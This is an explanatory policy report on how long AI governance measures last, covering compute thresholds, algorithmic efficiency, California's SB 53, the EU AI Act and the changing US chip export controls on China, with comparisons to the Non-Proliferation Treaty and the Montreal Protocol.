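# How long AI governance measures last, compared with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol

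## What does it mean for a governance measure to last?

AI governance is the rules, policies and institutions that governments and companies use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI). A governance measure is one of these, such as a law, a regulation, a treaty, a public institute or a company's published policy. Between 2022 and 2024, governments and companies adopted four main types of measure for the most advanced AI systems. Within a few years they had weakened, reversed, renamed or rewritten most of them, although they also tightened a few and turned some into law. By contrast, the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer since 1989. The word "last" needs some care in this comparison, because a measure can stay in force for decades and achieve nothing.

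### The four AI measures

Developers train an AI model by running a very large amount of data through a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. The largest training runs require many thousands of AI chips, which are processors that carry out a great many operations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones. Few companies can pay for training at this scale. Those that train the most capable models of the day are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

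A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a developer. A 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25. Compute appealed to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts and models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

American export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The current series of rules began in October 2022.

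A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. For instance, a company might promise to tighten security before releasing a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

State safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 and have since renamed them.

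### The two treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom are the five that qualify. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to acquire them. All other members may not acquire such weapons or seek help in making them, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives the membership as 190 states, or 191 if North Korea,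 which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is still counted. Iran may be the next to withdraw. In October, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the country as at a crossroads over its membership. A month later, Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior member of parliament had questioned the treaty's relevance after the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

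Under the Montreal Protocol, governments limit and phase out the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that screens out harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol controls nearly 100 substances, according to the website Chemistry for Sustainability. Governments agreed to it on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force on 1 January 1989. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, lists 198 parties, which is universal membership.

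### Who can undo a measure, and how

How easily someone can undo a measure depends a good deal on its legal form, and the forms make a rough ladder.

A voluntary pledge is the weakest kind of governance measure. A company that has pledged to follow a safety framework can rewrite or withdraw it by publishing a new version. Customers, staff and journalists may object, but the law usually doesn't prevent it. A binding obligation is a duty under a statute or treaty that a company or state cannot lawfully drop on its own unless the law provides an exit.

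An executive order is a written directive from the US president. It has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated, and it does not expire when the president leaves office. But Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide for Congress, that any later president can normally revoke it immediately by issuing a new order, without consulting anyone outside the executive branch. For example, in 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to put up a notice telling workers that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in 2009. Congress can cancel an order that rests on delegated power, but it rarely does, since the president can veto the attempt. One study that Richards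 cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

Agency rules take more work to undo. Congress often leaves the details of a policy to a federal agency, which writes regulations with the force of law. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that to repeal a rule, an agency must generally use the same procedure it used to make it. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones and issues a final rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. Opponents can then sue, and the agency must give the court good reasons for the change and show that it considered people who had relied on the old rule. Congress can also overturn a rule, either through ordinary legislation or through a fast-track procedure under the Congressional Review Act.

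One exception that matters a lot for AI is export-control rules, which are exempt from the requirements of advance notice, public comment and delay. In January 2026 the Commerce Department used that exemption to issue the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then officials had reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with a presumption of denial. The new rule replaced that with case-by-case review, subject to conditions, and took effect on the day it was published. So although the chip controls are agency rules, the government can change them almost as fast as a president can change an executive order.

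A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and unless a court strikes it down, only a later statute can change it. In the United States, that takes majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it. For example, several executive orders imposed sanctions on Russia, and after Congress wrote those sanctions into statute, a president could no longer end them just by issuing a new order, but first had to meet the statute's conditions. The EU's AI Act belongs in this category too, since amending it takes the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

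One government can leave a treaty, but it cannot repeal it for the others. To leave the NPT, a state must give all other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests in jeopardy. Changing the text is much harder than leaving. A majority of all parties must approve an amendment and then ratify it, and both majorities must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol allows some changes to be made more quickly. Its parties can alter the schedule for an already controlled chemical through an adjustment, which binds all parties without new ratification.

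The ladder ranks procedures, but procedure only partly determines how long a measure lasts. A popular executive order may survive several presidents, and a legislature with the votes can repeal an unpopular statute within months. Much depends on whether a measure creates groups with an interest in keeping it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback.

### Four tests of durability

Political scientists do not agree on what makes a policy durable. In *The Quest for Durability*, a study of climate policy, Jordan and Moore (2020) start by defining a durable policy as one that endures and stays influential over a particularly long time. Some of the scholars they review ask only whether a law persists in its original form, while others want to see it grow stricter. There is no accepted minimum period, though many writers look for survival through at least one electoral cycle. That standard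 is easier for a treaty to meet than for an executive order. Jordan and Moore separate a policy's instruments, goals and outcomes, since any one of these can last without the others.

For AI measures it helps to treat compliance separately as well, which gives four tests:

1. Legal force: is the measure still in force?
2. Content: are its goal and the main duties that serve it intact?
3. Compliance: do the people and organisations under it obey it?
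4. Effect: does it still reduce the risk that was the reason for adopting it?

The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country passes a statute requiring any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to let outside experts test, before release, whether it can help make biological weapons. Suppose also that, at the time, building a model with that ability takes at least 3 × 10^26 operations. The threshold is a third of that minimum, so it covers every dangerous model.

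Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as researchers find better ways to train models. If it doubles every year, the compute needed for the dangerous ability halves every year, so after *t* years it is 3 × 10^26 ÷ 2^*t* operations. That figure drops below the threshold after about 19 months, when 2^*t* reaches 3. After two years, a developer can build a dangerous model with 7.5 × 10^25 operations and release it without any test. The statute is still in force and unamended, and every developer obeys it, so it passes the tests of legal force, content and compliance but fails the test of effect.

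A measure fails through obsolescence when it stays in force but no longer covers what it was meant to cover, because the technology has changed. Jordan and Moore describe a similar problem called policy drift, with the example of a welfare benefit that nobody raises in line with inflation. Recipients still get the benefit, but it buys less each year.

A measure is reversed when the body that adopted it, or that body's successor, repeals, suspends or rewrites it. If a new government in the invented country abolished the testing law in its tenth month, that would be a reversal, whatever the state of the technology. If a developer trained a model with 4 × 10^26 operations and skipped the test, that would be non-compliance, because the law was in force and still covered the models it was meant to cover. Inspectors and fines can reduce non-compliance, but they can't prevent obsolescence, which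 involves no offence to punish.

A measure can remain legally in force after the government has abandoned it. The AI Diffusion Rule was a US regulation that required licences for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the most advanced models. It took effect in January 2025, and companies were due to start complying with most of it by 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the audit office of Congress, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was operating as if it were not. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally rescind the rule until 19 November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips. The Diffusion Rule would therefore have passed a test of legal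 force for about eighteen months after the government had reversed it in practice.

### When a measure should not last

Jordan and Moore warn against treating durability as a virtue and every revision as a loss. Long-lived policies on farming and transport, for example, have locked in polluting ways of producing and consuming, and environmentalists would be glad to see them end. A policy that nobody can revise also preserves its designers' mistakes and may fall behind new scientific evidence or technology. Jordan and Moore note that some policies may endure because they are too ineffectual for anyone to bother opposing, which would make survival a bad sign. The invented testing law could end up in that position, since developers who can cheaply stay under the threshold have little reason to lobby for its repeal.

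The NPT also has an obsolete provision, Article V, which promises non-nuclear states a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. It was included because engineers in the 1960s hoped to use such explosions to dig canals and harbours. The article remains, though the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their programmes decades ago. It does little harm, but an outdated number in an AI law could do much more, because officials and the public might still believe that someone was testing the dangerous models.

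The test of content therefore has to cover the goal and the main duties, not every figure. Jordan and Moore borrow a scheme from the political scientist Peter Hall, who distinguished a policy's goals, which rarely change, from its instruments, which change more often, and the settings of those instruments, which change most often. A compute threshold is a setting. If lawmakers in the invented country lowered theirs from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, they would be changing the statute to preserve its purpose. At the assumed rate of progress, they would gain one more year before dangerous models again fell below the threshold, but more developers of harmless models would also have to pay for tests. If they instead raised it to 10^27, the amendment would look much the same on the page, but some dangerous models would escape testing from the first day.

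## Have compute thresholds been overtaken by better algorithms?

President Trump revoked the first American compute threshold in January 2025, before better algorithms could make it much less effective. California later put the same figure, 10^26 operations, into a statute. That law is in force, but in 2026 Anthropic trained some of the models that advanced the frontier with less compute than the threshold. The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and probably still covers most of the models that worried its lawmakers.

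### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators have to choose which models to examine for dangers before anyone has examined them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was the best available basis for that choice. A developer can estimate it before training and calculate it easily afterwards. An outsider, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning trade secrets. The threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will generally end up with a weaker model. And since compute costs money, a high threshold does not affect small firms.

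Compute is also a rough guide to risk, since a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong objective. The link between compute and capability is based on scaling laws, which are patterns researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts text.

By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26. Caputo (2025) points out that regulators could see which companies were scaling up by tracking scarce resources such as chips and energy, and could roughly predict what the next model could do.

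Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve as a first filter, because they did not think it measured danger well enough to settle what a developer must do. Crossing the threshold would oblige a developer to notify the government and evaluate the model, and the results would help determine the safeguards. They accepted that rising algorithmic efficiency would weaken the link between a fixed threshold and a given level of risk, though they expected this to happen gradually. They said regulators should update the threshold in response, so their case for thresholds depends on regulators doing so.

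### An executive order and the AI Act

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Crossing the threshold did not bar a company from releasing a model.

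The order lasted about fifteen months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that only two publicly available models had exceeded the 10^26 threshold by April 2025, three months after the revocation, so few if any released models can have exceeded it while the order was in force. In the terms used earlier, the order was reversed, and obsolescence had little to do with it.

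Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

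### How quickly does a fixed number go out of date?

The invented testing law described earlier assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it rises about sixfold. They began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* in this way:

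*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models within three generations of Meta's Llama. The models in each generation share a training recipe, so differences between them should come from compute. *k* averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or roughly 6.

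The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because *k* is. One generation of Llama gives a rate of fourfold a year and another gives twentyfold, and the full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold a year.

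If efficiency rises by a factor *g* every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start takes 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* after *t* years. The rates above give these results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 53 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
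| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 months |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a capability that once took 10^26 operations falls below even the European threshold after 15 months. After three years, it is less than half of one percent of the original amount.

These figures rest on strong assumptions. One is that progress continues at a constant rate, but the rate has probably changed already. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best scores on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. Another is that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues assumed because they lacked the data to test it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations help large training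 runs much more than small ones. If so, the third-year figures are probably too low, since a method that saves a lot of compute at 10^26 operations may save little at 10^24. The formula also relies on treating capability as a single number and on every developer having the best methods, although those outside the leading companies may not learn of them for some time.

### Too few models, or too many?

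Better algorithms let capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. By October 2025, the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were below the threshold of 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or trick into ignoring their safeguards than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

At the same time, companies keep buying more compute, which pushes ordinary models over the thresholds. Kumar and Manning tried to forecast how many models would cross them. They took Epoch AI's records of notable models from 2017 to 2023 and projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. Then they divided this training compute between large and small models in the same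 proportions as in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it. The largest model's share has varied a lot from year to year, so they drew it at random from a range and ran the forecast many times.

The median forecast was that 165 models would have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median was 81 models, up from two, with an interval of 45 to 148. Yet only 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest training run, so many models above the fixed thresholds would be well behind the frontier. The law could cover fewer models than this, because some companies release models only in China, or more, because companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties.

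Anthropic's own figures complicate this forecast. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. The totals include the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's largest models may still be above 10^26, since, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to that post, the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable having exceeded it.

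Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic is only one company and McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But Kumar and Manning relied on outside estimates of compute. If those estimates are as far off for other companies as they were for Anthropic, the count of models above 10^26 is too high. By 2028 the threshold could cover dozens of unremarkable models and still miss some of the best.

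### Laws that define a frontier developer by 10^26

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which must also have had annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

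The definition covers any company that has ever begun such a run, so one large model brings a company under the law for good. Anthropic would stay covered even though most of its models are smaller. A company that never exceeds the threshold is not covered, however capable its models are. Even for covered companies, important duties apply only to frontier models, those above 10^26. A covered company can therefore release a very capable model below the threshold without the transparency report it would owe for a larger one. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, outside the scope of regulation.

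The problem could spread, because *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. It could also affect any future treaty. backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures weaken proposals to enforce international agreements by monitoring large clusters of chips, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which may still be more than 10^26.

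### What training compute leaves out

Developers first pretrain a model to predict text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that the later stages usually added only around 1% to the compute, but could improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They nevertheless advised regulators to count pretraining alone, partly because the extra compute was small and partly because companies repeat the later stages many times. A recital to the EU's AI Act instead says that the total should include the later stages.

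Even an accurate total of training compute can be a poor measure of what reinforcement learning has achieved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

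Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on answers produced by a larger one, and the small model gains some of the larger model's ability. The small model's own training run does not include the compute used to train the larger model, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of efficiency. The EU's recital counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would include producing the answers but not necessarily training the model that produced them.

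Users can also get more out of a finished model by letting it work for longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in *More compute, more capability* by giving the same models different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The paper compares results by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. About 8% of the tasks in the test suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In a simulated network attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

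Training compute, which a developer reports once, does not reflect any of this extra capability. But a larger token budget does not necessarily bring a weak model up to the frontier. AISI found that newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so the quality of the trained model still mattered a great deal. The gains were largest on tasks where a model could check its own work, such as programming. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, extra tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference.

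### Can lawmakers keep the number up to date?

The usual reply is that lawmakers can change a threshold. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements as one reason. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but does not appear to have done either yet.

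California's procedure for changing its threshold, which is still 10^26, is slower. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology must reassess the definitions by 2027 and every year after that, taking account of technical progress and of thresholds in federal and international law. The department can recommend changes, but only the Legislature can make them. If efficiency does rise sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability could fall by five-sixths between annual reviews.

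Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs. At the sixfold rate, this would offset about 15 months of progress, and on Kumar and Manning's median forecast it would roughly double the number of models above the threshold by 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, opposes the change. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he says leading models are at about 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argues that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help their richer rivals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the same objection to a draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

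Even if regulators could change the threshold quickly, they would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler saw reasons for both. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but regulators might raise it if the models it covers turn out to be harmless, or if falling costs bring in many small developers who would struggle with the paperwork.

### Other triggers

Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the largest training run so far and cover every model within a factor of ten of it. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, this rule would cover a steady number of models, around 15 a year. But it would release models from oversight as soon as bigger ones appeared, even if no one had learned to manage the older models' risks. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

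Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would take some account of better algorithms, which limits on compute alone do not. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A compute threshold that counted only pretraining might have the same effect.

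A capability-based trigger applies to what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit flaws in well-defended software. This is much closer to the actual risk, and better algorithms do not make it obsolete. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and thorough tests are expensive. AISI's results also indicate that the same model might pass or fail depending on how many tokens the testers allow, so a law of this kind would have to set a minimum testing budget and keep that number up to date too. Heim and Koessler proposed using compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens next. This would still miss any dangerous model below the compute threshold, so the threshold would have to be set low.

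A company-based trigger applies to the developer and can use revenue, which is easy to check from company accounts and isn't directly affected by algorithmic efficiency. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 shows that the bill uses revenue only to narrow the group of developers that have crossed the compute threshold. If legislators dropped the compute condition and applied the duties to all of a large developer's general-purpose models, they would cover every Claude model released in 2026, whatever its training compute. They would still miss a small start-up that found a much more efficient way to train a dangerous model.

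## Why have US chip export controls changed direction so often?

A government can restrict who buys the chips that large training runs require instead of setting rules for the runs themselves. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the restrictions several times. Changes are easy to make because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the controls, can make them with a new rule, a letter to one company or an announcement. Some changes were responses to Nvidia, which kept designing chips just under the limits. Others came from a dispute over whether to keep computing power from China regardless of the consequences or allow some sales because they serve American interests.

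### The first limits and the chips that fitted them

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the rule covered advanced chips, supercomputers and some chipmaking machines.

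A chip needed a licence only if it crossed limits on both its arithmetic speed and how quickly it could exchange data with other chips. Large training runs depend on both, because thousands of chips have to share results constantly. Nvidia's A100 crossed both limits. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering China the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. Nvidia later modified the more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. These chips were still very good for training, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

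BIS closed this gap a year later. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, its highest score is used.

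The controls covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop companies from buying a larger number of smaller chips instead, BIS also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 was covered if its density was 1.6 or more, and a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 was covered if its density was 3.2 or more.

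Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs about 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, just below the limit of 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9, just below the limit of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it without a licence. The H200, which Nvidia sells elsewhere, performs about 1,979 trillion of these operations a second. Its TPP is 15,832, more than three times the main limit.

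### Why the H20 was better than its score

The H20 does less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but its memory is faster, at about 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the H100. The 2023 rule did not limit memory speed.

Arithmetic speed usually matters most for training, because the chip processes many pieces of text together and so uses each weight many times after reading it from memory. A company would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and connecting that many more chips adds delays.

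A finished model, however, writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers, which take up 70 gigabytes. An H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read them all and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds just to read them, so the H20 is faster for a single user. With many users at once, the chip can read the weights once for all of them, and the H100's faster arithmetic matters more.

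The H20 became more useful as developers found that models could do more if they ran for longer on each problem. It could also help with part of training, since reinforcement learning requires a model to generate a huge number of attempts.

### Stopping and restarting sales

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, which effectively stopped sales. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without writing a new rule. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion. In July the company said that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

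The department's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left exporters unsure whether an older licence requirement still applied, which officials do not seem to have intended. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. The Diffusion Rule had replaced that requirement with a broader one, which BIS was no longer enforcing. The think tank FDD (2026) says that Chinese firms could buy advanced components without a licence for over a year as a result. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (Wise, 2026), guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 confirmed the 2023 requirement.

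The largest loosening followed Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping in October 2025. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on case-by-case review put this into effect. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits, while AMD's MI325X, a rival chip, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Unlike in 2023, when Nvidia designed a chip to meet the existing limits, the government seems to have chosen these limits to suit existing chips.

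Under the rule, sales must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS revises export review policy for advanced AI chips destined for China* (2026) explains that Chinese buyers must also screen their own customers, including anyone who would use the chips remotely. China may receive at most half as many chips as sellers supply to the United States, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

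Sales started slowly. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that "very few" H200s had reached China, as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then the government had licensed 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to export. It is unclear how many arrived, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which takes these figures from congressional records.

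### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can rent time on chips in other countries without importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China can use remotely at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

In November 2026 the government restricted such rentals. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. Shopping and social media companies can still use rented chips for their recommendation systems. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips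 sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that someone will divert them to China. American companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s, which can together perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second, or about 2.4 × 10^25 a year at full speed. A Chinese company could therefore stay under the rule's limit and still rent enough chips to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about five months at full speed, or in about a year at the 40% of full speed that is more typical of large runs. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take more than four years at full speed.

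BIS adds together the chips in data centres that operate as a single network. A company might still stay below the limit by renting fewer chips at each of several unconnected sites, although it could not easily use them together for one training run.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Some chips needed no licence because the buyer did not appear to be Chinese. The best-known case is the Singapore company Megaspeed, described in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on Chinese-headquartered buyers, a holding company owned by the executive Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million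 in cash. It then obtained a commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing, and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. One of them may have been Aivres, an American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on a US trade blacklist, but companies can sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls do not stop Chinese firms from buying chips inside the United States.

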